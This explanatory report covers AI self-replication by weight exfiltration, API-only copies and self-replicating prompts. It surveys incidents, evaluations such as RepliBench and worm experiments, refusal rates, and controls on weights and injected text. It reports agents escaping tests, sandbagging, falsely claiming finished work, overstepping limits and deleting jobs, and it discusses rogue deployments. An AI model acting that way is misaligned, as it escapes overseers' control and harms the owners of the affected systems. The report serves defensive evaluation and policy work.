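In late January 2026, Moltbook gave OpenClaw agents a public place to read each other's posts. Many of these agents could also rewrite their own files, so the conditions for self-replicating text looked unusually good. The main difficulty was establishing who had written the posts. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes a "thick fog of war" over whether people had faked a given post, had heavily prompted an agent to write it, or had left the agent more or less to itself. Amin, Salminen and Jansen (2026), in *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?*, used 41,300 Moltbook posts to identify the types of agent active there, and noted that how widely such agents vary in behavior was still poorly understood.

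None of this establishes that a post on Moltbook led agents to pass it on, and that their copies led other agents to do the same. Similar posts would not be enough to show it, because agents built on the same model often produce the same thing independently. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. In another, several agents with no guidance on subject matter titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". A phrase that appears all over Moltbook might have spread from agent to agent, or it might be something their model tends to write. To tell the difference, researchers would need the agents' logs and their owners' prompts as well as the posts.

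There is better evidence that people were interested in helping agents spread. A project called Moltbunker advertised a hosting network on which agents could copy themselves without a central gatekeeper. eggsyntax thought it was probably a cryptocurrency scam that would never work, but thought it plausible that someone would build a working version within a year. Another developer openly wanted to create self-replicating agents and release them.

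eggsyntax also mentions ClawHavoc, a major real-world example of an attack through add-ons for agents. Such an attack can reach many agents, but it counts as self-replication only if the affected agents go on to distribute the add-on themselves. By the time of the essay, in March, Moltbook had lost nearly all its momentum, while the use of OpenClaw was still growing very quickly. The agents had become more numerous, but the most visible place for text to spread among them was fading.

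### A persona that helped train its successor

The best-documented spread of AI-related text outside the laboratory relied on people. In 2025, some chatbot personas, mostly on GPT-4o, persuaded users to share prompts that produced the same persona for others. *Persona self-replication experiment*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, reports that OpenAI ended this spread by training later versions against supporting such personas, sending suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removing GPT-4o from its chat interface. The prompts are still available, but pasting one into a different model usually doesn't reproduce the same persona.

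The experiment tested whether a persona with better tools could move to another model. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 224 conversations so that it would readily adopt an "awakened" persona taken from Reddit. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the persona then specified what a successor should preserve. Claude turned this into a plan for 50 new conversations and wrote the user's side, while the persona wrote the replies. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on these conversations.

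To test whether the persona had taken hold, the researchers asked each model, without the persona's prompt, to rate seven possible identities from −2 to +2, then subtracted the average rating of the other six from that of the awakened one. The difference was −1.08 for the original GPT-4o, +0.88 for the version they had trained, and +1.38 for the successor. The post interprets this as a sign that the persona chose better training material than the researchers had. That is possible, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because a model already trained to favor the persona wrote the replies in the second set.

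In another test, the original persona was shown pairs of answers, one its own and one the successor's, and had to pick its own. It was right 58% of the time over 50 pairs, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, though with so few pairs its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 44% to 71%. Both models were given the persona's prompt. Without the prompt, the successor was easy to recognize, and the original picked its own answers 98% of the time. Most of the resemblance therefore came from the prompt, and much less from the new training.

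The results for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, were weaker. Fine-tuning it on the same conversations raised its preference for the persona only from +0.25 to +0.42. When the fine-tuned Llama was also given the prompt, the original could not tell Llama's answers from its own. But the post gives no comparable result for Llama with the prompt alone, so it is hard to know whether the training helped at all.

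The post argues that a persona doesn't need to steal weights if it can find another model capable of running it well enough. The experiment supports a modest version of this claim. The persona helped design its successor, but the researchers supplied the helper, ran the training and paid for it. The experiment also illustrates a kind of spread that doesn't fit neatly under either weight exfiltration or self-replicating prompts, since the new model had its own weights and no assistant obeyed an injected instruction.

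### Real systems reached during tests

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several cases in which models had reached other people's real systems during tests, and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed another (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). Anthropic's summary of its four incidents doesn't mention any copied weights. Its models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, and Anthropic found no other goals and no coordination between agents. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes an intrusion later traced to OpenAI's test models. Hugging Face's early findings were that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, with no evidence of tampering with public models.

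Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic had not overlooked another serious break-in among those transcripts, though an earlier, much smaller search had missed one. But a scan for internet access could easily miss a model that started copies of itself inside the company's own network.

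### Unauthorized agents inside AI companies

METR studied that possibility in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. The main finding, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), concerned a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own although no person knows about it or has allowed it. METR thought it plausible that the companies' agents could have started a very small one, and that they had a motive to do so.

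Such a deployment does not require exfiltrating the weights, because they are already on the company's servers, along with the hardware and software needed to run them. But the agents remain where the company can find them and switch them off. METR concluded that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

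METR did not report finding a rogue deployment. The evidence for motive came largely from agents that deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish a hard task, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent might still start extra copies without permission just to get more help with its work, much like the overeager agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

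These conclusions date from the first half of 2026, and METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Developers have since built considerably stronger models, so the reassuring part of the finding may no longer hold.

### Confirmed cases and cases that could go unnoticed

Several statements bear on whether either route has occurred in the wild, but each covers only what one organization could see. METR's statement about power-seeking comes from its report on March to June 2026. OpenAI reported no real incident when it disclosed its simulated self-replicating injections on September 25. Anthropic's transcript search, completed after August, covered its own tests and training environments. None of these statements confirms a case of either route outside a test, and none extends to December 2026. Måløy's injection in Copilot for Word was a researcher's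 demonstration, not an outbreak.

The lack of a confirmed case is good evidence against a large, harmful outbreak, because many victims would have noticed one. It is much weaker evidence against small outbreaks. For example, an email could make an assistant copy the email's injected instructions into a few replies, do no other damage, and stop spreading after two hops. Recipients may see only some odd wording. Even a company that finds the injection may treat it as a single incident and never check whether another company's assistant also passed it on.

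A quiet API-only copy could be just as hard to spot. Its owner might have approved the first copy and forgotten about it, in which case there would be no break-in to investigate. An open-weight model on a hijacked GPU would be easier to notice, but an administrator who found it might reasonably assume that a human intruder had installed it and delete it. To show that another copy of the model had installed it, someone would have to preserve the logs and trace the connection back to a machine that may belong to a different organization.

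## How capability evaluations measure self-replication on each route

Small outbreaks could go unnoticed on either route, so any early warning will probably have to come from testing systems before they spread. The published tests cover weight replication much better than API-only replication or self-replicating prompts. Their success rates are easy to misread because researchers define attempts differently and exclude different failures.

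### RepliBench

The broadest set of tests is *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It divides autonomous replication into four domains: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, exfiltrating the model's weights, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running for long periods. The four domains contain 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families.

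AISI's *RepliBench* announcement describes some of the test families. One measures whether an agent can open an account with a cloud provider, and another whether it can get weights past security measures of varying strength. A third measures whether it can fool a simple version of the Know Your Customer identity check that banks use. In the "recursive replication" family, an agent has to set up a copy that can make a copy of its own. The tests ran in a sandbox, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

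Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, scoring above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when only the hardest variants counted. The models tested could rent cloud servers and exfiltrate weights that had only simple protection. They failed the identity check completely, and they struggled with more realistic defenses and with setting up agents that would keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2025 were not a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

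The 50% refers to a measure called pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 6.7% of single attempts reaches 50% on this measure, if the attempts are independent. Suppose replication took four steps and a model had a 6.7% chance of success per attempt at each. It would complete all four about 6% of the time with ten tries at each step, but only about once in 50,000 times with one try at each. Real attempts fall somewhere in between, because an agent can usually repeat a failed installation, but a bank that catches a forged ID may not let it try again.

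AISI chose to test components of replication because a model that can't do all of them probably can't replicate by itself. But AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try. So the tests become less useful as models get better at them.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60%. The five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were good at obtaining money and computing power but weaker at setting up copies and keeping them running.

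Those scores are more than a year old. In the discussion of *Personality Self-Replicators* in March 2026, eggsyntax asked whether AISI was still running the tests. A researcher who had left the institute almost a year earlier guessed that it was still using them or something derived from them, since it normally retests new models and publishes results only occasionally. The Palisade and Toronto experiments provide more recent evidence on setting up copies, and agents in both did so fairly often.

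Models sometimes failed RepliBench tasks because they claimed to have finished without doing anything, refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped a part that seemed unethical. Failure is therefore weaker evidence of inability, since a model that avoids a task may still be able to do it. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). It found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging, though a few noticed the test and behaved differently. The search covered models from 2025 and could not have caught a model that kept its intentions out of its written reasoning.

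### SOCK

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on five smaller tasks, apparently with one attempt at each. The tasks ranged from duplicating a file to copying the agent's code into a neighboring container. The models completed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task.

None of the tasks involved moving a model's weights, and the agent didn't have to start the code it had copied to the other container, so even a perfect result would not show a complete hop. The study also calls its tests the first benchmark for self-replication in language models, but RepliBench came earlier.

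The number of tasks passed is more useful for safety than the overall score, because a model that copies itself slowly and wastefully has still copied itself. The overall score may matter for comparing efficiency. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but came last, with 7.58 out of 100, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed only two and tied for first place with 52.76. Raizada and colleagues reward speed, low use of resources and leaving few traces, and they combine the tasks with a geometric mean, which a couple of very low scores can drag down. They explain that Gemini 2.5 Pro was slow and went over its resource budget on two tasks.

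### Combining the steps

The success rate of a whole attempt is the product of its step rates, provided each rate is measured only over attempts that completed the previous step. Suppose an agent finds a machine's flaw in 80% of attempts, gains control in 53% of those, and starts a copy in 88% of the attempts in which it gained control. It completes the whole sequence in 0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 = 37% of attempts. If attempts were independent, it would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries.

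This calculation is easy to get wrong with real data. For the Toronto worm, Guan and colleagues report rates of 82%, 44% and 88%. Multiplying all three gives 32%, but the correct figure is 39% (44% × 88%), because the 44% is a share of all attempts, including those in which the agent never found the flaw.

Guan and colleagues also report average success rates per machine for gaining control: 52% for published software flaws and 55% for more general weaknesses such as bad configuration. These are higher than the 44% rate per attempt because they average the rates of individual machines. For example, if an agent takes one machine on the first try and another on the tenth, it has succeeded in two of 11 attempts, or 18%, but the average of the two machines' rates (100% and 10%) is 55%. The rate per attempt shows how much effort the agent wastes, while the rate per machine is a better guide to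 how well a typical machine resists, because a few difficult machines don't dominate it.

Estimates that combine results from separate steps can miss failures between those steps, even when the arithmetic is correct. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, when an open-weight model was tested, the agent that broke into the target had to start a second agent to do the copying. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 30 runs but started the second agent in only 15. Separate tests of breaking in and installation would have missed this problem, although more runs failed at this point than at any later step. An evaluation of weight replication should therefore include complete runs. Recording the separate steps is still useful because it shows where a better model or harness would make the most difference.

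### Whether refusals count as failures

Air and colleagues left out runs in which the model refused the task when they calculated their main success rates. Counting refusals as failures changes some results much more than others:

| Model in control | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% (of 36) | 73% (of 40) |
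| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% (of 36) | 15% (of 82) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% (of 48) | 27% (of 59) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 | 19% (of 47) | 7% (of 124) |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B are level in one column, but in the other Qwen3.6-27B succeeds almost twice as often. The rate without refusals estimates what a model can do when it cooperates. This is the right measure for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The rate over all runs estimates how often a request to the model, as its developer supplies it, leads to a working copy. That matters more for a model like GPT-5.4, which people can use only through its developer's service.

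Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time at the first hop, never at the second and 78% of the time at the third. The model was the same at every hop, so the difference must come from the task and how the researchers presented it. Air and colleagues tried many wordings, and their overall refusal rate depends on how often they used each one. A developer who wants to know how well refusals protect its service should report the refusal rate for each wording and pay most attention to the lowest.

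Leaving out refusals can distort the results too. The remaining runs may come mostly from wordings the model did not refuse, and those wordings may also have made the task easier or harder. A model that stops halfway without openly refusing, as some did on RepliBench, still counts as an ordinary failure. To measure ability cleanly, researchers would first have to train the refusals out of a test copy, which Air and colleagues did not do.

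### Testing the harness, the model and the defenses together

Guan and colleagues argue that evaluators have underestimated small models by testing them with simple harnesses. They cite a risk assessment that rated all 17 models it covered as low-risk for cyberattacks because none completed a whole attack against modern defenses. Their worm, which used a small open-weight model, shows that a model of that size can do much more with a harness built to supply the technical knowledge it lacks. The worm didn't face modern defenses, however, so it doesn't contradict the assessment's result.

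AISI has measured the effect of the harness more directly. After two weeks of work on the harness for one leading model, the model's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by almost ten percentage points. With the best harness, the model reached a 25% success rate using 13% of the tokens it needed with an unimproved one. Further training can also help. Guan and colleagues mention a study in which eight hours on an H100 GPU, split between training and refining prompts, improved a 32-billion-parameter model's performance by over 40%. That much GPU time costs roughly $20 to $32 at the rental prices in the Palisade study.

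For weight replication, evaluators should score a particular model in a particular harness, and the score is out of date when either improves. This matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't take the weights back if somebody writes a better harness after the release.

Evaluators also need their own way to check whether a copy exists. The Toronto worm could change its own code, so Guan and colleagues did not rely on its logs alone. They also examined the machines directly, and counted a copy only when the logs and the machines agreed. Such checks are necessary because models can report work they haven't done, as some did in RepliBench.

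Finally, the tests should include realistic defenses, placed according to whether the model's weights are public. For an open-weight model, the machines it is trying to take over should have firewalls, intrusion detection software, and administrators who respond. A guarded model must first get its weights out of the network that holds them, so the defenses should surround the weights. The two tests need separate scores, because a model that can break into a neglected server may be unable to get past its own developer's security. RepliBench's weight tasks are a start on testing guarded models, and AISI was also building ControlArena, which simulates an AI company's environment with realistic security.

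### A separate score for API-only copying

If evaluators require the agent to move a model's weights, they will record a successful API-only copy as a failure. This requirement can make a large difference. In the Toronto tests on machines with GPUs, the agent succeeded 94% of the time when copies could rely on an outside model, but 69% of the time when each copy needed its own model.

RepliBench can partly fill this gap because it scores weight exfiltration separately, so an evaluator interested in API-only agents can ignore that domain. The other three domains still apply, but imperfectly. The recursive replication tasks require the agent to set up weights on each new machine, which an API-only agent wouldn't need to do, so low scores there may underestimate how easily such an agent could spread. The former AISI researcher said that the institute had analyzed API-only copying internally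 but that he hadn't managed to get much discussion of it into the paper.

*Personality Self-Replicators* proposes measuring five things, using complete agents such as OpenClaw or Claude Code:

- whether the agent can build a hosting service that would be difficult to shut down
- whether it can open and fund an account on such a service and start itself there
- whether it can keep itself running there for about a week
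- how often it chooses to do this, across a range of personas
- whether it can and does make further copies

eggsyntax separates the first two because a person might build the hosting service for profit, in which case an agent could spread without being able to build one. For the same reason, evaluators could leave the first test out and lose fairly little. It is also the most dangerous of the five to run, since success would produce a working piece of infrastructure for rogue agents.

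One commenter expected self-replicating agents to make many copies and spend little on each. An agent with enough cryptocurrency for about 500 million tokens of model use could give it all to one copy, or divide it among 100 copies with about five million tokens each. Most of the 100 might fail within days, but the strategy could still succeed if a few found a source of income. A test of whether one copy lasts a week would score this strategy poorly. Evaluators could instead count how many copies an agent makes before it stops, and how many of those come to support themselves.

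Another commenter warned that testing agents one at a time could miss what they can do in a group. The concern is reasonable because the Toronto worm relied on several copies trying the same machines, but testing a whole population costs far more and is harder to contain. It would make sense to start with single agents and test groups only if some single agents come close to supporting themselves.

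The commenter who used OpenClaw for research thought he could not get an agent to spread itself even if he tried, because the model would be unwilling, not because it lacked the intelligence. If he was right, a test that combines ability and willingness would have given a low score that was a poor measure of the danger, because somebody could switch the agent to a more compliant model. Evaluators should therefore measure ability by instructing the agent to spread, and willingness by giving it no such instruction.

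The objections about the cost of models and about websites that block bots are reasons to run the tests. Evaluators who simulate websites without the checks that stop bots will overestimate the agent's abilities. Testing on real websites would be more accurate, but it would also expose the open internet to an agent instructed to spread. A reasonable compromise is to simulate the services and keep the checks, as RepliBench did with email and text-message verification.

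### Measuring text across many products

Weight replication depends heavily on general ability, which accounted for almost half of the variation in the Fudan models' success rates. But when AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The attacks covered many kinds of harm, not specifically self-replication, but the result suggests that general ability is a poor predictor of how well a model resists self-replicating text.

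The more basic difference is in what evaluators need to test. Guan and colleagues point out that in earlier work on self-replicating prompts, the language model was mainly the environment in which the text spread, or its target, rather than the attacker. Whether the text spreads depends on many products and the settings their owners chose, so a developer's test of its own model gives only part of the answer.

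Four measurements would cover most of what matters. Two of them, the obedience rate and the pass-on rate, are the probabilities in the formula for the reproduction number. Evaluators should measure the obedience rate from a single reading, and count the pass-on rate whether or not the assistant does anything else harmful.

Fidelity is how much of the text survives over several hops. Evaluators need to check both whether the text still spreads and whether it still does what its author wanted, because the mind virus experiments showed that one can be true without the other.

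The last measurement is how the text moves between different models. If five models are in common use, there are 25 combinations of sender and receiver, including those where both run the same model. Testing all 25 is not especially difficult. Finding out how often assistants of each kind exchange messages is harder, because only the companies that run the products are likely to know.

Which assistants contact each other can determine whether a self-replicating prompt spreads. Suppose each affected assistant exposes ten others to the text, and 20% of all assistants run a weak product that passes it on 30% of the time, while the rest pass it on 1% of the time. If contacts are random, each affected assistant produces an average of 10 × (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.68 new ones, so the text dies out. But if the weak product is popular in one industry, and 70% of its contacts are with assistants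 running the same product, each affected assistant running it produces an average of 10 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 2.1 more, so the text spreads even though the overall share of weak assistants is the same.

A fixed list of test messages also becomes less informative over time, as developers train their models to resist those messages. Evaluators could therefore also report how long it takes a skilled person, or an automated attacker such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, to write text that keeps spreading. AISI has made a similar measurement for jailbreaks. It tested two models released six months apart, and the time an expert needed to get past the safeguards rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours.

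### What AI companies do with the results

AI companies used to give replication tests more formal weight. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework, ties safeguards to what its models can do. The first version, from September 2023, set a threshold at which a model "shows early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", according to a comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. A model that reached that threshold would need stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, which include protection against theft of the weights.

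According to Air and colleagues, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, made replication a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3 safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI made a similar change in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which moved replication from a tracked category to a research category, so the results of replication evaluations no longer determine whether OpenAI can release a model.

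Anthropic (2026) said it restructured the policy in version 3.0 because fixed capability thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected. When models approached a threshold, nobody could tell whether they had passed it. Anthropic also said that one company acting alone might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards planned for more capable models. The announcement doesn't mention replication, and its example of an ambiguous threshold is biological weapons.

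The argument from ambiguity is fairly convincing for the original wording, because "early signs" is so vague that success on 15 of 20 RepliBench families might or might not qualify. It is less convincing for replication in general, because testers can check whether a copy on a new machine answers requests. That result is much clearer than anything available for biological weapons, where Anthropic found even a long laboratory trial inconclusive. Most of the ambiguity is about how well defended the target should be, which a company can specify in advance.

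*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post published before version 3.0, criticized the 2024 version of the policy for saying nothing about a model exfiltrating itself, apart from a brief note on replication. The older policy had aimed at "containment", which covers both a model getting out and somebody stealing it, while the 2024 version referred only to security. The post acknowledges that the older policy hardly dealt with self-exfiltration at ASL-3 either.

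The change made less practical difference than it might seem, at least at first. Anthropic had already applied ASL-3 safeguards to some models in May 2025, and the replication threshold would have triggered the same protection. Version 3.0 also requires a public risk report every three to six months, which could include replication results. However, the company no longer commits in advance to what it would do if those results were bad.

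### Results that should prompt action

For an open-weight model, the decision has to come before release. The worrying result would be that the model, run in the best harness available and with its refusals trained away, finds machines with ordinary defenses, breaks into them and starts copies that can do the same. Copies can try again, so even a 10% success rate would be serious if each copy could find more than ten suitable machines and try each of them once before somebody shut it down. The Palisade and Toronto results don't reach this level, because their targets were undefended, but they are close enough to justify testing against defended machines before every major release of open weights.

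Guarded weights call for a stricter standard, because one success is enough to put a copy outside the developer's control. A small test with no successes therefore offers little reassurance. GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in 85 runs, which is good evidence that its true success rate in that experiment was below about 3.5%. But a model with a 1% chance of getting its weights out on each attempt would have about a 43% chance of never succeeding in 85 test runs, and a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 real attempts. Developers should therefore act on partial success, such as an agent getting past one of several layers of security, before a test shows a complete escape.

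For API-only agents, the important result is an agent that pays its own costs for about a week and produces a copy that does the same. Copying the files is already easy, so it should not count for much. Companies that host models and servers would need to know quickly if an agent achieved this result, since they are the ones who can act on it.

A test result for self-replicating text applies only to the product and settings tested. A company should act if any text it finds would produce more than one new copy per affected assistant in any group of its customers. If each affected assistant reaches 20 others, the text crosses that threshold when each recipient has a more than 5% chance of obeying it and passing it on. Acting on such a result is easier than withdrawing a model, because the company can update the product to stop the text from working. But the company has to repeat the test after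 each update and whenever a customer gives the assistant permission to send mail, because either change can alter the result.

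## Which controls limit one route and which limit both

Most of the available controls limit only one route. Guarding a weights file makes it harder to copy the model to an outside server, and training an assistant to ignore injected instructions makes it less likely to spread a prompt that arrives by email, but neither control limits the other route. A few controls on machines, accounts and credentials affect both routes, though usually one more than the other.

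### Guarding the weights file

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls on model weights. Several restrict who can reach the weights. A second employee must approve requests for access, only approved company devices can log in to the systems that hold weights, and privileged cloud accounts must reauthenticate every hour. Sensitive operations fail if the request comes from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. Other controls restrict where the weights can go. Storage rules prevent anyone from writing them to a location outside the company's security perimeter, and an egress limit slows data leaving the network.

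Encryption makes stolen weights useless to anyone without the key. The research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights and describes five levels of security, with stricter encryption at higher levels. At the lowest level, developers encrypt weights on a best-effort basis. At the second, they keep all keys in a key management system and never send weights over public or unencrypted connections. Ordinary hardware must decrypt the weights to run the model, so the fourth level adds confidential computing, in which the processor protects data even while using it. RAND recommends confidential computing only "when available".

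A developer needs many such controls because a single gap is enough for a thief. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company that co-wrote the RAND study, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. The evidence that the controls work is mostly expert judgment and the fact that companies use them. RAND describes its levels as a starting point rather than a complete standard, and Anthropic's list describes the controls the company has installed but not how they performed against an attacker.

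### What an egress limit can and cannot slow

Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress limits in May 2025, along with its other ASL-3 safeguards. With these limits, security systems can block unusually heavy outgoing traffic. Because the weights are so large, a thief who stays under a low enough limit needs so long to copy them that somebody should notice before the transfer ends. To set the limits, Anthropic also had to work out how data leaves its systems, which it says improved detection generally.

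If a developer lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the network that holds its model's weights, a one-terabyte weights file would take 100 days to copy out. Under the same cap, 200,000 copies of a 50-kilobyte self-replicating prompt could leave every day.

The same cap protects small models less well. Kimi K3 would take 156 days to transfer, but the 119-gigabyte Qwen model from the Palisade study would take only 12. If the developer noticed the transfer after ten days, the median time to detect an intrusion in Mandiant's figures, the thief would have a tenth of the terabyte file and 84% of the Qwen file. Neither model would be complete, but the Qwen transfer would finish two days later.

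The main difficulty with capping outbound traffic is that a developer also has to send answers to its customers. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, sends out four terabytes, which is more than the size of the model's weight file. No company could run such a service with all its traffic capped at 10 gigabytes. RAND notes that the need for constant online access makes models hard to isolate. It recommends that people work with the weights through software that makes copying them difficult, since most uses don't require the whole file. For the fourth level, it adds output limits built into the hardware, which should hold even if an intruder has taken over the software.

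None of this affects injected text. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes a similar problem with technical know-how, which has no single file to guard and can sometimes be passed on in a brief conversation. Injected text is even harder to contain because it isn't secret and travels through channels that have to stay open.

### When the model is already inside

Weight security is mostly designed to stop human thieves. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They aren't meant to stop state programs that specifically target the company, or "sophisticated insiders", who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An AI agent working on those systems has much in common with such an insider. In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic wrote that it occasionally gave Claude Mythos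 Preview relatively sensitive internal access.

This may explain why Anthropic, in the February report, rated weight security as only a "weak" mitigating factor against Claude Opus 4.6 copying itself to an outside server. Anthropic relied more on monitoring, the model's apparent lack of motive, and the limited harm it expected from an escaped copy. It also suggested that catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it.

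That was a reasonable view of Opus 4.6, but it depends on an escaped copy being unable to do much, and Anthropic has since built considerably stronger models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition, thezvi is unconvinced that the company can reliably stop future models from exfiltrating themselves, and sees no reason to presume that the escape of Anthropic's strongest internal model at the time would do little harm.

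The August edition lists the same ten controls. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so outsiders can't judge how complete the protection is. Anthropic also wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop state attackers who use novel methods. It expects the problem to get worse, partly because stricter customer checks and similar measures make it harder to use a model without safeguards by other means, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

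Simple mistakes can also defeat a network boundary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three of the company's summer incidents to a misconfiguration in a test environment run by another organization. The models had internet access that nobody meant to give them. An egress limit depends on the same kind of configuration, and every supplier that handles the weights has to get it right.

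### Making assistants less likely to obey and forward text

Each control on self-replicating text lowers one of the three quantities in the formula for the text's reproduction number. Training and warnings mainly reduce the chance that an assistant obeys the text. OpenAI now trains its models against self-replicating injections, and a one-paragraph warning almost completely stopped the mind viruses that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested. Both measures put little burden on the people who use assistants. But training protects only the models that receive it, and a warning protects only the agents whose owners add it. Neither fixes the underlying problem that models don't reliably distinguish instructions from data.

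Anthropic's August report gives an economic argument that injections are hard to use on a large scale. As ai.rud.is summarizes it, anyone who could reliably hijack other people's agents could use them as a free source of AI computing, so there is already a strong financial incentive. No large operation of this kind is known to have succeeded. This is fair evidence that sustained hijacking for profit is hard. It is weaker evidence that self-replicating text is hard to spread, because the assistant only has to forward one message rather than do hours of useful work.

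Firmer separation of data from instructions has to come from software outside the model. Zha and Wang start from the observation that reading can be more dangerous than writing. A file with an attacker's text in it does nothing until the agent loads the file again and treats the text as something to act on. Their defense has four parts:

- It locks the agent's main configuration files so that the agent can't rewrite them.
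- It keeps free-form summaries out of the memory that the agent loads automatically.
- It blocks the agent from rereading a file that contains untrusted text while the agent is still able to take risky actions.
- It suspends risky actions after the agent has read something untrusted from outside, such as a stranger's message.

Zha and Wang prove that under this defense an agent cannot save an attacker's text, read it back and then take a risky action because of it. The proof assumes that the software checks every time the agent reads saved text, always tracks which text is untrusted, and enforces the limits on actions. It doesn't assume that the model can resist the attacker's text, which is an advantage over training.

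Taken literally, though, the defense would delay replies to ordinary email. Zha and Wang count sending a message as a risky action, so an assistant that had just read a stranger's email could not answer it until an outside procedure cleared the content. Ordinary work continued in their tests on one framework, but before using the defense, an office would need to know how often a mail assistant gets stuck.

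### Human approval and narrower permissions

Owners could provide the missing check by reading each message before it goes out, and they would not have to catch every infected one. In the earlier example, where each copy of a text led to two more, the text would die out if owners stopped more than half of the infected messages. Owners might also notice something odd and report it.

People pay less attention to a check that rarely finds anything. Anthropic describes its own employees' review of commands from its coding agent as weak, probably because almost none of the commands they see are malicious. Most employees also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without approval. Approval may work better for email, which is easier to judge than a computer command, but reviewers would get bored in the same way. If one outgoing message in 10,000 is infected, someone who reviews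 50 a day will see an infected one about once every 200 days.

Approval also has to apply to every agent. ai.rud.is recounts an incident at Anthropic in which old instructions led an agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. One of the sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this, because the company's monitoring didn't cover the sub-agents.

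The most certain way to stop text from spreading is to take away an assistant's ability to write and send. When Zha and Wang removed both permissions on one framework, the text could neither persist nor spread, but the agent could no longer do its job. They explain that a permission covers a type of action, whatever the reason for it. An assistant uses the same permission to forward a quarterly report and an infected message. A milder option would be to limit how many people an assistant can write to without approval, which would reduce the number of readers each infected assistant can reach and let most office work continue.

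These permissions can also stop an agent from making its first copy, as long as its owner still controls it. In the example from *Personality Self-Replicators*, the agent could not have copied itself to a cloud server without access to its owner's cloud account. But none of the text controls work on a model running on hardware that its original owner doesn't control, because whoever runs that copy, or the copy itself, decides what the prompt contains and which tools the model has.

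### Patching machines and protecting credentials

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues test four parts of replication, and only exfiltration concerns the weights file. Controls on the other three can therefore limit a copy that runs only through an API as well as one that runs on exfiltrated weights, and a few of these controls also help against self-replicating prompts.

Patching closes the software flaws that let a copy break into a machine. In Palisade's test of Qwen3.6-27B, about one in three attacks on an easy target produced a working copy. At that rate, a copy that could find 12 such targets would produce about four more copies, and owners would have to patch more than nine of the 12 to stop the growth. Patching has no effect on an agent that rents its server. A software update can block one way that injected text spreads in a particular product, but there is no general patch for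 a model's tendency to confuse data with instructions.

Attackers also have ways in besides unpatched software. In a September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) argues that the greater risk is AI making attackers faster and more wide-ranging at every stage of an attack, and that commentators focus too much on AI developing new exploits. If that is right, patching must be combined with sound configuration and well-protected passwords. The Toronto worm supports this, because it gained control through weaknesses such as bad configuration about as often as through published software flaws.

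Credentials matter on both routes. An API-only agent needs one credential to call a model and usually another to use a server. Stolen login details helped the Palisade agents take over machines. An assistant hijacked by injected text can do more damage if it holds more credentials. However, protecting them may not stop the text from spreading, because the assistant already has permission to send mail.

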